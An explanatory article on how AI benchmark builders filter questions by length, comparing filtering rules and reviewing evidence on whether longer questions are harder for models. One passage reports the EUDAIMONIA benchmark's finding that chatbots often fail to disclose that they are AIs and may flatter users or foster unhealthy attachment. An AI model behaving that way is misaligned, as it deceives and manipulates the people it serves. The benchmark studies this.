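# Filtering benchmark questions by length, and what it does to the results

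## What a benchmark score claims, and what "length" means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. Benchmark builders usually discard some candidate questions before publication, sometimes because of their length. A length filter is a rule that removes every question shorter or longer than a set limit. Applying one is called trimming, and the shortest and longest questions, which a filter might remove, are called the tails.

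### From item pool to score

Benchmark builders start by collecting candidate items. An item is one question or task, together with everything else the model is given when it answers, such as an attached document or a list of options. All the candidates together make up the item pool, which often draws on several sources. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that builders wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of them, reused data from older benchmarks in 42.6%, drew on human exams and other existing material in 38.2%, and generated items with a language model in 31.2%.

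Builders then filter the questions, removing duplicates, items with a wrong answer key, and items that every model already gets right. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions, the organisers tried each question on several leading models before anyone could submit it. A question with one exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. A length filter is applied at the same stage but takes far less work, because the builder only has to count the length of each question.

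Finally the builders run the models on whatever is left and average the results. If *n* items survive, and *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the usual score is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

Each of the *n* items left after filtering has a weight of 1/*n* in the score, and removed items have a weight of zero, even if items like them are common in real use.

### What the score is a claim about

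Most people care about that average because of what they can infer from it. If a model scores 82% on a set of contract questions, a law firm will want to conclude that the model understands contracts and will do about as well on those in the firm's own files. Understanding contracts is the construct, the ability the benchmark's builders want to measure. The mix of contracts in the firm's files is the target distribution, the real cases the firm takes the score to describe. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often skip these inferences and report a benchmark result as if it were the capability.

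*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the educational testing theorist Kane, in which an evaluator makes four inferences: from a performance to a score, from the score on these tasks to performance on all similar tasks, from there to performance in the real domain, and from there to a decision. Each inference rests on assumptions that need their own evidence.

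A length filter first matters when a benchmark score is extended to "all similar tasks". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A single percentage tends to obscure the difference. Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars because it has to allow for the luck of which questions the builders included. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even the wider error bars cover only questions that could have been included. If the builders removed every question over 300 words, the error bars apply only to questions of up to 300 words.

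A benchmark's name is weak evidence of the construct it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks with the same stated concept ranked the models alike. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks of different concepts often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. Two benchmarks can disagree without either being faulty, because their builders may have defined the same word differently, so the definition needs to be written down. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks outside evaluators to define the construct precisely,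 state its scope, and acknowledge whatever the test excludes, which here includes questions removed by a length limit.

### Two ways the claim fails

The standard account of what can go wrong is about tests for people. It comes from the psychologist Messick, whose 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* names two major threats to validity.

Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of what it should measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition. Students take it without calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on a benchmark that reuses AIME questions is therefore poor evidence of how well a model calculates with harder numbers.

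Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability being tested. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge written in needlessly difficult prose, which makes weak readers lose marks even when they know the subject. Items can also be irrelevantly easy, when stray clues let some test-takers answer correctly without the ability. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists formatting artifacts, quirks of the answer key, and leakage (the model has already been exposed to the test items) as likely sources of this variance in AI benchmarks.

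Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment, so test developers can only try to keep each one small. He also conceded that "irrelevant" is a contentious label. If a job requires reading skill as well as subject knowledge, a heavy reading load is fair in a test meant to predict performance in that job, but unfair in a test meant to measure knowledge alone. Most disputes about length filters are about whether reading skill is part of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

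### How builders choose their items

The review by Bean and colleagues is the broadest evidence on how often AI benchmark builders consider any of this. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those, kept 445, and recorded how the builders of each benchmark had defined the ability, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions. The percentages are somewhat rough, because agreement was only moderate when a second reviewer coded a sample of 46 papers (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences.

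Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what its builders intended, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

On the choice of items, the review starts from the observation that any benchmark is a sample from a much larger set of items that its builders could have used. How they drew the sample therefore matters a great deal:

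- Convenience sampling means taking whatever data is at hand. It was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks and part of the method in another 27.0%.
- Criterion sampling means keeping the items that satisfy some rule. It played a part in 46.2% and was the only method in 10.8%.
- Targeted sampling means mapping out the space of tasks and picking items deliberately from within it. It played a part in 55.2%.
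- Random sampling from a defined space played a part in just 17.1%.

A length filter is a form of criterion sampling, which selects items by a rule. That isn't wrong in itself, but the rule can only select from what the pool already contains, and it may select for the wrong thing. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on legal search, makes this criticism of earlier benchmarks meant to test how well a system uses context. Their builders reused existing items, and most of their filters only ensured that each item worked as a search item, so it was unclear how many items required any context.

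In one of their eight recommendations, Bean and colleagues advise builders to make items representative of the whole task space, preferably by random sampling or by stratified sampling, which divides the space into groups and draws from each. They also advise checking the quality of every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets. They add that a small, well-designed set can support stronger conclusions than a large one. On that view, any harm from trimming a benchmark comes from which items are removed, not from the smaller size alone.

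### Five things people call length

"Long question" can refer to at least five quantities. Four are amounts of text: the question, the context that comes with it, the answer options, and the reference solution, a worked answer that the benchmark's builders keep for marking and don't show to the model.

| Part | Text | Characters | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The pool opens at 9 and shuts at 5. It also shuts from 12 to 1 each day. | 72 | 18 | 20 |
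| Question | How many hours a day is the pool open? | 38 | 9 | 10 |
| Options | 6 hours / 7 hours / 8 hours / 9 hours | 28 | 8 | 8 |
| Reference solution | From 9 to 5 is 8 hours. Take off 1 hour for the break. The answer is 7 hours. | 77 | 19 | 22 |

The character counts include spaces and punctuation, but not the slashes between the options. Tokens are the chunks that a model's software cuts text into before the model processes it. The table assumes the simplest case, in which each word, number and punctuation mark is one token. Real tokenizers break rare words into pieces and differ in how they treat spaces and digits, so the same text has different token counts for different models. Word counts suit English prose well enough, but they mean little for computer code or for Chinese, which is written without spaces between words.

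These choices decide which items stay in the benchmark. Suppose a builder wants to drop items of fewer than ten words. The pool item's question has nine words, so a filter that counts only the question removes it. A filter that counts everything the model sees keeps it, because that comes to 35 words. If the limit is ten tokens instead of ten words, the item stays even when the filter counts only the question. A filter described only as "minimum length 10" could be any of these.

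The lengths of a benchmark item's parts can also vary independently. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built an artificial benchmark called NonsenseQA out of random words. They set question length and option length separately, using five to twenty words for a question and one to six for an option. In ordinary benchmarks, a one-line question may come with a hundred-page report.

The fifth quantity is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, measured in minutes or hours. It can't be worked out from any count of the text. "Prove that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third" is a dozen words long and could take a good mathematician days, while finding the signature date in a forty-page lease takes under a minute.

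### Shortcuts and semantic matching

Length also matters because it may affect how easily a model can use a shortcut, which is a way of reaching the correct answer without the ability the item should test. NonsenseQA, for example, has meaningless questions and random "correct" answers, so a model choosing among the four options should score about 25%. Nowak and colleagues found that some models scored above 95% in the usual multiple-choice format because they picked up the pattern of correct answers in the worked examples before each question.

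Semantic matching is a subtler shortcut. The model chooses an answer or passage because its wording or meaning resembles the question's, when the task should have required more than that.

> Question: Why do the leaves of a plant kept in the dark turn pale?
> Options: (a) The plant makes less green pigment in the dark. (b) The pot is too small. (c) The soil is too salty.

Option (a) is correct, and it is the only one that repeats "plant" and "dark". A program that measured only lexical overlap, the share of words two texts have in common, would choose it without knowing any botany. A language model can do the same by matching related meanings, even when the texts share no words.

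Relying on meaning can help or hurt a model, depending on the question. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on nested sentences, some describing plausible events ("the mouse the cat chased") and others implausible ones ("the cat the mouse chased"). When asked what a given character did, models without extended reasoning were right 78.8% of the time on plausible sentences and 51.2% on implausible ones, which means much of their apparent grasp of grammar was a sense of what usually happens. On questions about the consequences of a chain of events, the models did worse on plausible sentences because they followed familiar associations to wrong answers.

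Researchers look for shortcuts with a partial-input baseline, which measures how often a model is still right when given only part of an item, typically the options without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a small model trained on options alone reached substantial accuracy on unseen items from popular benchmarks. Such a result may not indicate a shortcut, because a model may work out the question from the options and then answer it. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore also asks the models to guess the missing question, and flags an item only if they choose the right option and their guess doesn't match the real question.

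Some papers use "semantic matching" to mean a method of marking answers, rather than a shortcut the model uses to reach them. In the replacement that Nowak and colleagues propose for the usual format, the model writes out its answer in full, a second program compares that text with each option, and the option closest in meaning counts as the model's choice.

### Why trimming cuts both ways

Suppose a benchmark builder drops every contract question with more than 2,000 words of context. If the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge of contract law, the long documents mostly add reading load, which is irrelevant difficulty in Messick's sense, and the trimmed benchmark is probably the better test. But if a law firm plans to give the model entire leases, keeping track of a clause across forty pages is part of the ability, and the trimmed benchmark no longer tests it. Dropping very short questions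 poses the same problem, because a three-word question may be a badly copied fragment or may be how customers type.

So a length filter can reduce construct-irrelevant variance and cause construct underrepresentation at the same time, and nobody can tell from word counts alone which effect is larger.

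## How length filters work and why builders use them

Builders use a handful of rules to filter questions by length, and these rules can remove quite different items from the same pool. Whether the removal matters depends on why the builder set a limit.

### Five rules on one list

Suppose a pool holds thirteen questions with these lengths in tokens:

6, 8, 14, 20, 25, 31, 40, 52, 66, 80, 150, 400, 3,500

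The numbers are made up, but real pools often have this shape, with many short questions and a few very long ones. In the table, *L* is the length of a question.

| Rule | Keeps a question if | Limits on this list | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits at both ends | *a* ≤ *L* ≤ *b* | 10 and 3,000 (chosen) | 6, 8, 3,500 |
| Limit at one end | *L* ≤ *b* | 100 (chosen) | 150, 400, 3,500 |
| Percentile cut-offs | P₁₀ ≤ *L* ≤ P₉₀ | 9.2 and 350 | 6, 8, 400, 3,500 |
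| Interquartile range | Q₁ − 1.5 × IQR ≤ *L* ≤ Q₃ + 1.5 × IQR | −70 and 170 | 400, 3,500 |
| Standard deviations | *m* − 3*s* ≤ *L* ≤ *m* + 3*s* | −2,417 and 3,093 | 3,500 |

The 3,500-token question is the only one that all five rules remove.

A builder using fixed limits picks the numbers in advance. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of requests that real people had sent to a chatbot, uses limits of 10 and 3,000 tokens. A builder who wants to exclude only long items, or only short ones, sets one limit. *Amulet* (2025), a paper on judging conversations with panels of language models, filters one of its four sets of conversations this way, keeping only those in which every turn is under 300 words.

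The percentile rule sorts the questions by length and removes a chosen share at each end. P₁₀ is the length below which a tenth of the questions fall, and P₉₀ is the length below which nine-tenths fall. With thirteen questions, each cutoff lands between two lengths, and the usual method interpolates between them. With these cutoffs, the rule would discard about a fifth of a large pool even if every question in it were fine.

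Statisticians use the interquartile-range rule to flag outliers. Q₁ is the length a quarter of the way up the sorted list (the fourth question, 20 tokens), and Q₃ is the length three-quarters of the way up (the tenth question, 80 tokens). The interquartile range (IQR) is the difference between them, 60 tokens. The rule sets limits 1.5 IQRs below Q₁ and above Q₃, which gives 20 − 90 = −70 and 80 + 90 = 170. Because the lower limit is negative, the rule can't remove a short question. Most pools will give the same result, because lengths cluster near zero with a long tail of higher values. A builder can correct for this by applying the rule to the logarithms of the lengths. In this example, the limits become 2.5 and 640 tokens, and the rule removes only the longest question.

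The standard-deviation rule, or z-score rule, keeps every question whose length is within three standard deviations of the mean. The mean of the list is about 338 tokens and the standard deviation is about 918. Nearly all of that spread comes from the 3,500-token question, which raises the upper limit so far that the 400-token question stays in.

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, pooled the prompts of five AI safety benchmarks and tried both outlier rules on the prompts' lengths. The interquartile-range rule cut more of the long prompts, and they worried that this would make their analysis incomplete, so they used the standard-deviation rule. In three of the five benchmarks the median prompt had between 55 and 136 characters, and in the other two it had over 700. The interquartile-range rule would probably have affected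 those two most, and so changed the mix of benchmarks as well as the mix of lengths.

The interquartile-range rule can also flag far too much. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (Deng, Zhao and Huang, 2023) applied it to the number of turns in 87,957 shared ChatGPT conversations to make a chart clearer. The rule removed 8,412 conversations, or 9.6%, whereas it flags about 0.7% of bell-shaped data. More than a quarter of the conversations ended within two turns and about a third ran past ten, so the rule's lower limit was below zero and it removed only long conversations. Some of these ran to hundreds of turns, probably because the user never opened a new chat, but most were just the ordinary tail of the distribution.

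Limits calculated from a pool also change when the pool changes. In the thirteen-question pool, the percentile rule keeps nine questions, and a second run on those nine removes the 14-token and 150-token questions as well. The interquartile-range rule removes the 150-token question on its second run. Fixed limits remove nothing the second time. Anyone applying the same filter to new questions needs the original limits, so a builder who uses a calculated rule should publish them.

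### Length as a stand-in

Some builders limit length because long items are themselves a problem, for example because they cost more to run. Others use length as a stand-in for a fault that is harder to measure. A dispute over search data shows how this can go wrong. European rules require Google to share search data with competitors, and the European Commission has proposed suppressing long queries first because they are more likely to contain personal details. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) objects that the real risk comes from unique queries, and that a long query identifies nobody if many people typed it. The paper also points out that if the Commission fixes the limit using queries from 2025, it will suppress a growing share of the data as people get used to typing long, chatbot-style requests. A fixed limit in a benchmark can likewise exclude more questions over time if questions get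 longer.

### Missing information

The most common complaint about very short items is that they contain too little to work with. Lin and colleagues took their tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They removed queries under 10 or over 3,000 tokens, giving only the general reason that they wanted to control the quality and diversity of the tasks. The limits apply only to the user's query. With the earlier turns of the conversation included, the average prompt in the finished benchmark is about three and a half times as long as the average query.

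Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, apply the same two limits to a larger release of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, for their benchmark, ExpectBench. They say more specifically that the limits exclude "underspecified or unusually verbose prompts".

In both cases, length is a rough proxy. The minimum removes "What is the capital of Australia?", a complete question, because it has only seven tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one. It keeps "Make it better, like the one I showed you last time, but for the other client.", which has 19 tokens, although nobody could act on it without more information.

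Lin and colleagues cite the Australia question, from an older benchmark called AlpacaEval, as an example of a task that is too simple. They didn't need a length limit to remove tasks like it, because three language models later rated the difficulty of each task, and the builders dropped any task that all three found easy. Human reviewers then removed nonsensical tasks. These steps test for triviality and nonsense directly, so the length limit mainly saved time by leaving fewer tasks to check.

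The ten-token minimum fits poorly with ExpectBench's purpose. Li and colleagues study whether models can meet expectations that users reveal only in follow-up messages, and stress that real requests are often underspecified. Very short prompts leave the most unsaid, so those with clear follow-ups should be among the best test cases. The minimum is also stricter in some of the benchmark's nine languages than in others, because tokenizers split some languages into more pieces.

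"Verbose" is also an imprecise word for "long". A 3,000-token prompt is verbose if the writer could have said the same thing in 300, but many prompts are long because the user has pasted something in. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a request for a cover letter that includes a résumé and a job advertisement. It is well under the limit, but the same request with a ten-page academic CV might exceed it.

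ExpectBench also filters by the length of another text, the chatbot reply that the user pushed back on, which must have at least 450 tokens. Li and colleagues call this a proxy for prompt quality. The reasoning is that a good prompt draws out a substantial reply, which gives the user something to react to. The rule removes good prompts whose best answer is short, such as "Is this email polite enough to send to my boss?", and it makes the choice of prompts depend on how wordy the original chatbot was.

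*SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of select-all-that-apply questions, uses a close relative of a length filter. It keeps questions within a range on two readability scores, in order to remove "unclear or trivial questions". One of them, Flesch Reading Ease, depends on words per sentence and syllables per word:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and the benchmark accepts scores from 20 to 100. "What is photosynthesis?" is a clear question, but its three words have seven syllables, so it scores about 6 and the benchmark rejects it as too difficult to read. The formula was made for passages of prose, and in a single short question one long word can dominate the score.

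Short items can also carry too little information to separate good answers from bad. *PaliBench* (Metzger and Phophichit, 2026) tests translation from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, using passages that each have three published English translations. Metzger and Phophichit dropped a passage if any of its translations had fewer than 100 characters. Of 4,003 passages, 970 fell below this minimum, though many of those also failed another filter. They recognised that short text is often sound, since many single segments are just a form of address or "Yes, sir", which all three translators may properly render identically. Partly for that reason, they applied their filters to whole passages, which contain several segments. The minimum still removes short passages that are complete and hard to translate, such as a one-line statement of doctrine. Three translators might render such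 a line differently, and a benchmark with several reference translations is meant to capture those differences.

### Broken data

Length is a much better stand-in when the builder has looked at the outliers and knows what went wrong. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can answer questions by following citations from one scientific paper to another. The agent reads the papers section by section, and part of its score depends on whether it opened the right section. When the builders converted the papers from web pages, the software sometimes merged the main text and the appendix into one giant section. An agent that opened it would get credit for finding the right section without having narrowed down where the relevant text was.

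The builders therefore set a limit at the 99.9th percentile of section length, 70,015 characters, and dropped every item that relied on a paper with a longer section. This removed 27 of 1,038 items. That is 2.6% of items, rather than one in a thousand, because a single oversized section in any of an item's papers was enough to exclude it. Park and colleagues chose the limit to keep long but genuine sections, such as the dense methods sections in papers on large models.

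This is a length filter only in a narrow sense, because it doesn't measure the length of the question. It also catches only one kind of conversion error. Human reviewers had already retired 12 items because the text of a paper was missing, mangled or cut short, and no upper limit would have caught those. If a builder can detect the error directly, for example by checking for an appendix heading in the middle of a section, that is even better, because it would keep a genuine section of 80,000 characters.

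PaliBench similarly checks relative length, dropping a passage if the longest of its three translations is more than twice as long as the shortest. This rule removed 775 passages. Such a gap often means that the software matched the wrong stretch of text to the Pali original, but it can also occur without any error when one translator is terse and another is expansive.

### Cost, context limits and annotators' time

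Sometimes builders filter out long questions because the length itself is a problem. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so a 3,000-token question costs 300 times as much to feed in as a 10-token one. Every model also has a context limit, the most text it can take in at once. People who write answer keys or grade responses also need more time to read longer texts.

*Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how to evaluate written explanations, draws on a collection of graded English essays that range from 33 to 1,551 words. It excludes essays under 100 words because they might contain too little to be worth evaluating, and those over 500 because they might exceed the models' context limits or take human annotators too much time.

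The context limit is a weak reason for the filter here. A 1,551-word essay is roughly 2,000 tokens, and GPT-4-Turbo, one of the models behind the WildChat conversations, could take 128,000. Annotators' time is a better reason, since a person may well need three times as long to assess a 1,500-word essay as a 500-word one, but the study could have saved time by including fewer long essays rather than excluding them all. The filter may also affect who is in the sample, since beginners probably write many of the shortest essays and advanced learners many of the longest. The study balanced proficiency by drawing about 333 essays from each of three levels, but the filter had already removed the writers of unusually short and unusually long essays within each level.

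Builders who filter by length to cut costs may remove excellent questions because they can't afford to include them. Giving cost as the reason is a more modest claim than calling the removed items low quality, and it lets readers ask whether the budget could cover a few of them.

### Too few items to analyse

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models answer ordinary people's questions about digital privacy, safety and security. The team selected 450 questions from Reddit posts and excluded any over 1,000 characters, because the data contained few that long. They sorted the rest into short, medium and long, with a minimum number of each in every topic.

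The worry behind this is statistical. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for 50 questions and 18 points for 5. A separate score for five very long questions would therefore be close to useless. This is a reason not to report one, but it doesn't justify leaving the questions out of the overall average, where they do no harm.

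There may also have been enough long posts to use. The source contained three million posts, so even if only one in ten thousand had been over the limit, the builders would have had 300 to screen. The limit of 1,000 characters is only about 180 words. Someone who asks how an ex-partner keeps finding out where they are may need more than that to list the devices, the shared accounts and what they have already tried. The benchmark covers stalking and harassment, and its builders are particularly concerned about bad advice to people with complex safety needs, who are the most likely to write at length.

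### Suspected shortcuts

A builder might also remove the shortest and longest questions in the belief that they are the easiest to answer by a shortcut, but builders rarely document this reason. WildBench, ExpectBench, *Rubrik's Cube* and *SATA-BENCH* all cut at both ends, and none justifies the cut by shortcuts or semantic matching.

When builders do connect length with shortcuts, they usually mean the length of the answer options. People who write multiple-choice questions tend to hedge and qualify the correct answer, which makes it the longest, and a model can then choose it without understanding the question. Several recent benchmarks guard against this:

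- *TRIP-Evaluate* (2026), a benchmark on transport, requires the longest option to be at most 1.25 times as long as the shortest.
- *EgoTools* (2026), which asks about tools in first-person video, limits how far the correct answer's length may be from the typical length of the wrong ones. It also checks for too much lexical overlap between question and answer.
- *MedQA-MM* (2026), a set of medical questions with images, has a language model lengthen one or two wrong options when the correct one is the longest, so the question itself survives.

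None of these rules cares how long the question is.

Builders who suspect other shortcuts tend to test for them directly. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) defines word matching as finding the answer in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, so a simple program can sort items by whether word matching solves them. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) gives a model each question without the video and drops the questions it answers correctly. Park and colleagues gave three models only the paper where an agent would start its search, and dropped 68 items because the models could find the answer there without following any citation.

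A length limit is a poor replacement for these tests. A 10-token minimum keeps the earlier question about why a plant's leaves turn pale in the dark, which has 14 tokens, even though a program can answer it just by counting shared words. The same minimum removes "What is the capital of Australia?", which shares no words with its three answer options, all city names.

### Builders who keep the tails

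Some builders have used similar data without a length limit. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or letting them believe they are talking to a person. Like WildBench and ExpectBench, it starts from WildChat, and it takes the first user message of every conversation "regardless of its length". The phrase could refer to the length of the conversation, but the paper reports no limit on message length either, and its instructions for sorting messages by topic allow for one-word messages.

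A minimum length would have damaged the measurement of this construct because it could have excluded questions like "Are you a real person?", which has six tokens. Failing to disclose that it is an AI is one of the two most common failures on the benchmark, occurring in 63% of the relevant checks across 26 models.

Huang and colleagues also faced the cost problem, with 1.4 million English messages to screen, but they screened by content alone. A small, cheap model read all of the messages, a better one read those that remained, and an expensive one read the rest, which reduced the pool to 1,047 candidates. The sample still isn't neutral in length, because the screening kept only casual chat, which is probably shorter on average than requests for help with work.

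Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) went further in *KNIGHT* and aimed for a broad range of lengths, so that they could test models on both short and long questions. Their system generates multiple-choice questions from a network of linked facts. They report that the lengths roughly follow a bell curve and describe this as a balanced mix, but a bell curve puts most questions near the middle and very few at either end. The system also asks for single-sentence questions, so its longest questions are long only for a single sentence. A builder who wants enough very short and very long questions to compare would have to generate them deliberately.

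## What question length says about difficulty

Removing the longest questions makes a benchmark easier only if long questions are harder. Difficulty here means how often models get a question wrong, so it depends on the models as well as the question. Most simple comparisons suggest that longer questions are harder. Amanlou and colleagues, for instance, cite earlier studies in which models did worse on longer medical exam questions. It is less clear why, and the reason determines whether a length filter removes questions that need hard reasoning or ones that just take a lot of reading.

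### Three ways to make a question longer

"When was Springfield founded?" has four words. Each question in this table is longer, for a different reason.

| Question | Words | What the extra words do |
|---|---|---|
| When was Springfield, the capital of Illinois, founded? | 8 | Settle which Springfield the question is about |
| Was Springfield, the capital of Illinois, founded before or after Chicago? | 11 | Also add steps: a second date and a comparison |
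| My aunt moved last year and keeps sending me photographs of old buildings. When was Springfield, the capital of Illinois, founded? | 21 | Also add text that has no bearing on the answer |

The eight-word question is easier than the four-word one because the United States has many Springfields, and the extra words identify which one is meant. The eleven-word question is harder than the eight-word one because the model needs two dates and has to compare them. The 21-word question has the same answer as the eight-word one, so if a model does worse on it, the added text must be the cause. The 21-word question is probably not the hardest, even though it is the longest.

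As real questions get longer, they tend to change in several ways at once. Ten more pages of a contract give the model more clauses to track and perhaps another exception to apply, but they may also define an otherwise ambiguous term. A correlation between length and failure doesn't separate these effects.

### Longer mathematics problems fail more often

*Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) measured the correlation on 607 new mathematics problems. Experts, including researchers and International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, wrote the problems between November 2025 and January 2026. Each problem has a single whole-number answer, needs at least three steps of reasoning and comes with a full written solution. None was online when the models were tested, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

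Five models tried every problem five times. GPT-5 failed 42% of its attempts and GPT-4.1 failed 86%, while GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each failed about 70%. For each problem, Cabrera and colleagues averaged the five models' failure rates and compared the average with the word counts of the problem and its written solution.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the longest problem is also the most often failed, the second longest the second most often failed, and so on, and it is near 0 if the orderings are unrelated. The Spearman correlation with failure was 0.28 for problem length and 0.32 for solution length. Squaring these figures shows that problem length is associated with only about 8% of the variation in the failure ranking, and solution length with about 10%.

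Question length and solution length measure different things. The models never see the written solution, so its length can't affect their performance. It roughly indicates how many steps the problem takes, although it also depends on the method chosen and how fully it is explained. A short question can need a long solution. The paper's sample problem asks for which whole numbers *m* up to 30 there is no rectangle with area *m*¹⁹ and sides that satisfy a certain remainder condition. The problem is under 70 words long, but its solution has five steps, one of which splits into three cases.

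Because the models differ so much in ability, Cabrera and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model. This is a regression that estimates one overall trend and lets each language model depart from it:

*x* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*L* + *u* + *vL* + *ε*

Here *x* is the share of attempts that one language model fails on one problem, and *L* is the natural logarithm of the problem's word count plus one. The overall trend is *β*₀ + *β*₁*L*. For each language model, *u* shifts this line up or down and *v* changes its slope. The unexplained remainder is *ε*.

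The estimate of *β*₁ is 0.118, with a standard error of 0.037. Since *L* is a logarithm, doubling the length of a problem always adds about ln 2, or 0.693, to it. The expected rise in failure is therefore

0.118 × 0.693 ≈ 0.082

or about 8 percentage points. On this estimate, a 200-word problem fails about 8 points more often than a 100-word problem, and the standard error allows for anything from about 3 to 13 points. For solution length the slope is 0.137, which works out at 9 or 10 points for each doubling.

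Cabrera and colleagues report that the slope barely differs between the language models. The fitted lines look nearly parallel, and the estimated variance of *v* is only 0.006. But the standard deviation, the square root of that variance, is about 0.077, which is two-thirds of the average slope. Taken at face value, a language model one standard deviation below the average would fail about 3 points more often for each doubling, and one a standard deviation above would fail about 14 points more often. Equal slopes would mean that trimming moves every model's score by a similar amount. The data are compatible with that, but five models are too few to establish it. Some of the differences may also come from a ceiling, since a model that already fails 86% of its attempts can't get much worse.

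The paper calls its findings "descriptive rather than causal", with good reason. The problem writers tested each problem on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and rejected or revised any that the models solved. This removed short, easy problems, so the short ones that remain must be hard for some reason other than length. That would make the correlation between length and difficulty weaker than in an unfiltered pool. But if the writers made easy problems harder by adding conditions, they also made them longer, which could have strengthened the correlation.

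The regression also treats the five models' results on a problem as independent, although an unusually hard problem raises all five failure rates. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that future work add a term for each problem. There were few very long problems, so the trend is least certain at the lengths that an upper limit would exclude.

### Lengthening the same problem

A better way to isolate the effect of extra text is to make the same problem longer. *Can LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) does this with the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school math problems. GPT-4-Turbo expanded each problem into a longer story four times, each time starting from the previous version, under instructions to keep the meaning, the answer and the order of the description the same. The resulting benchmark is called E-GSM.

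Average accuracy fell by 15.3 points from the original problems to the fourth round for four commercial models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini) and by 17.4 points for four open ones. All of these models are long out of date, so the size of the drop is mostly of historical interest. The table shows the results for two of them when told to think step by step.

| Round | Average tokens | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
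|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 94.1% | 80.9% |
| 1 | 192 | 91.8% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 302 | 87.6% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 364 | 84.6% | 68.2% |
| 4 | 386 | 81.0% | 64.4% |

Length alone doesn't explain these numbers well. The first round added 115 tokens and lowered Claude's score by 2.3 points, while the last added only 22 tokens and lowered it by 3.6. It is more likely that each round of rewriting damaged some of the problems.

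One of the paper's own examples supports this. In the original problem, a mother buys cocoa for $4.20, laundry detergent for $9.45 and pasta for $1.35, and pays with $20, so her change is $5. In the first rewrite, she also picks up "a few more items". The rewrite omits their prices, so nobody can work out the change, yet Xu and colleagues present it as an example of excellent quality. Their three annotators checked 200 rewritten problems and rated only 11 as poor. If they let problems like this one through, more than 11 were poor.

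Xu and colleagues also applied two automatic filters. One removed rewrites that seemed to have lost information from the original. The other removed any problem that three of the tested models answered correctly in fewer than 20% of twelve attempts. The second filter removes some impossible problems, but also valid ones that the longer text had made too hard, which would hide part of the effect.

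Even so, some of the drop probably comes from having more text to keep track of. Xu and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from the last round and traced 23 to a failure to extract the stated conditions correctly. They also found that prompting GPT-3.5-Turbo to list the conditions and the goal before solving the problem raised its accuracy by 2.5 points on the original problems and 5.3 points on the longest versions.

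The paper's second argument is much weaker. Within the original GSM8K, the problems that GPT-3.5-Turbo got wrong were longer than those it got right. Longer problems might just need more steps, so Xu and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of steps in GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers and tested for a linear trend between steps and length. They got a P value of 0.15 and concluded that they had eliminated difficulty as an explanation.

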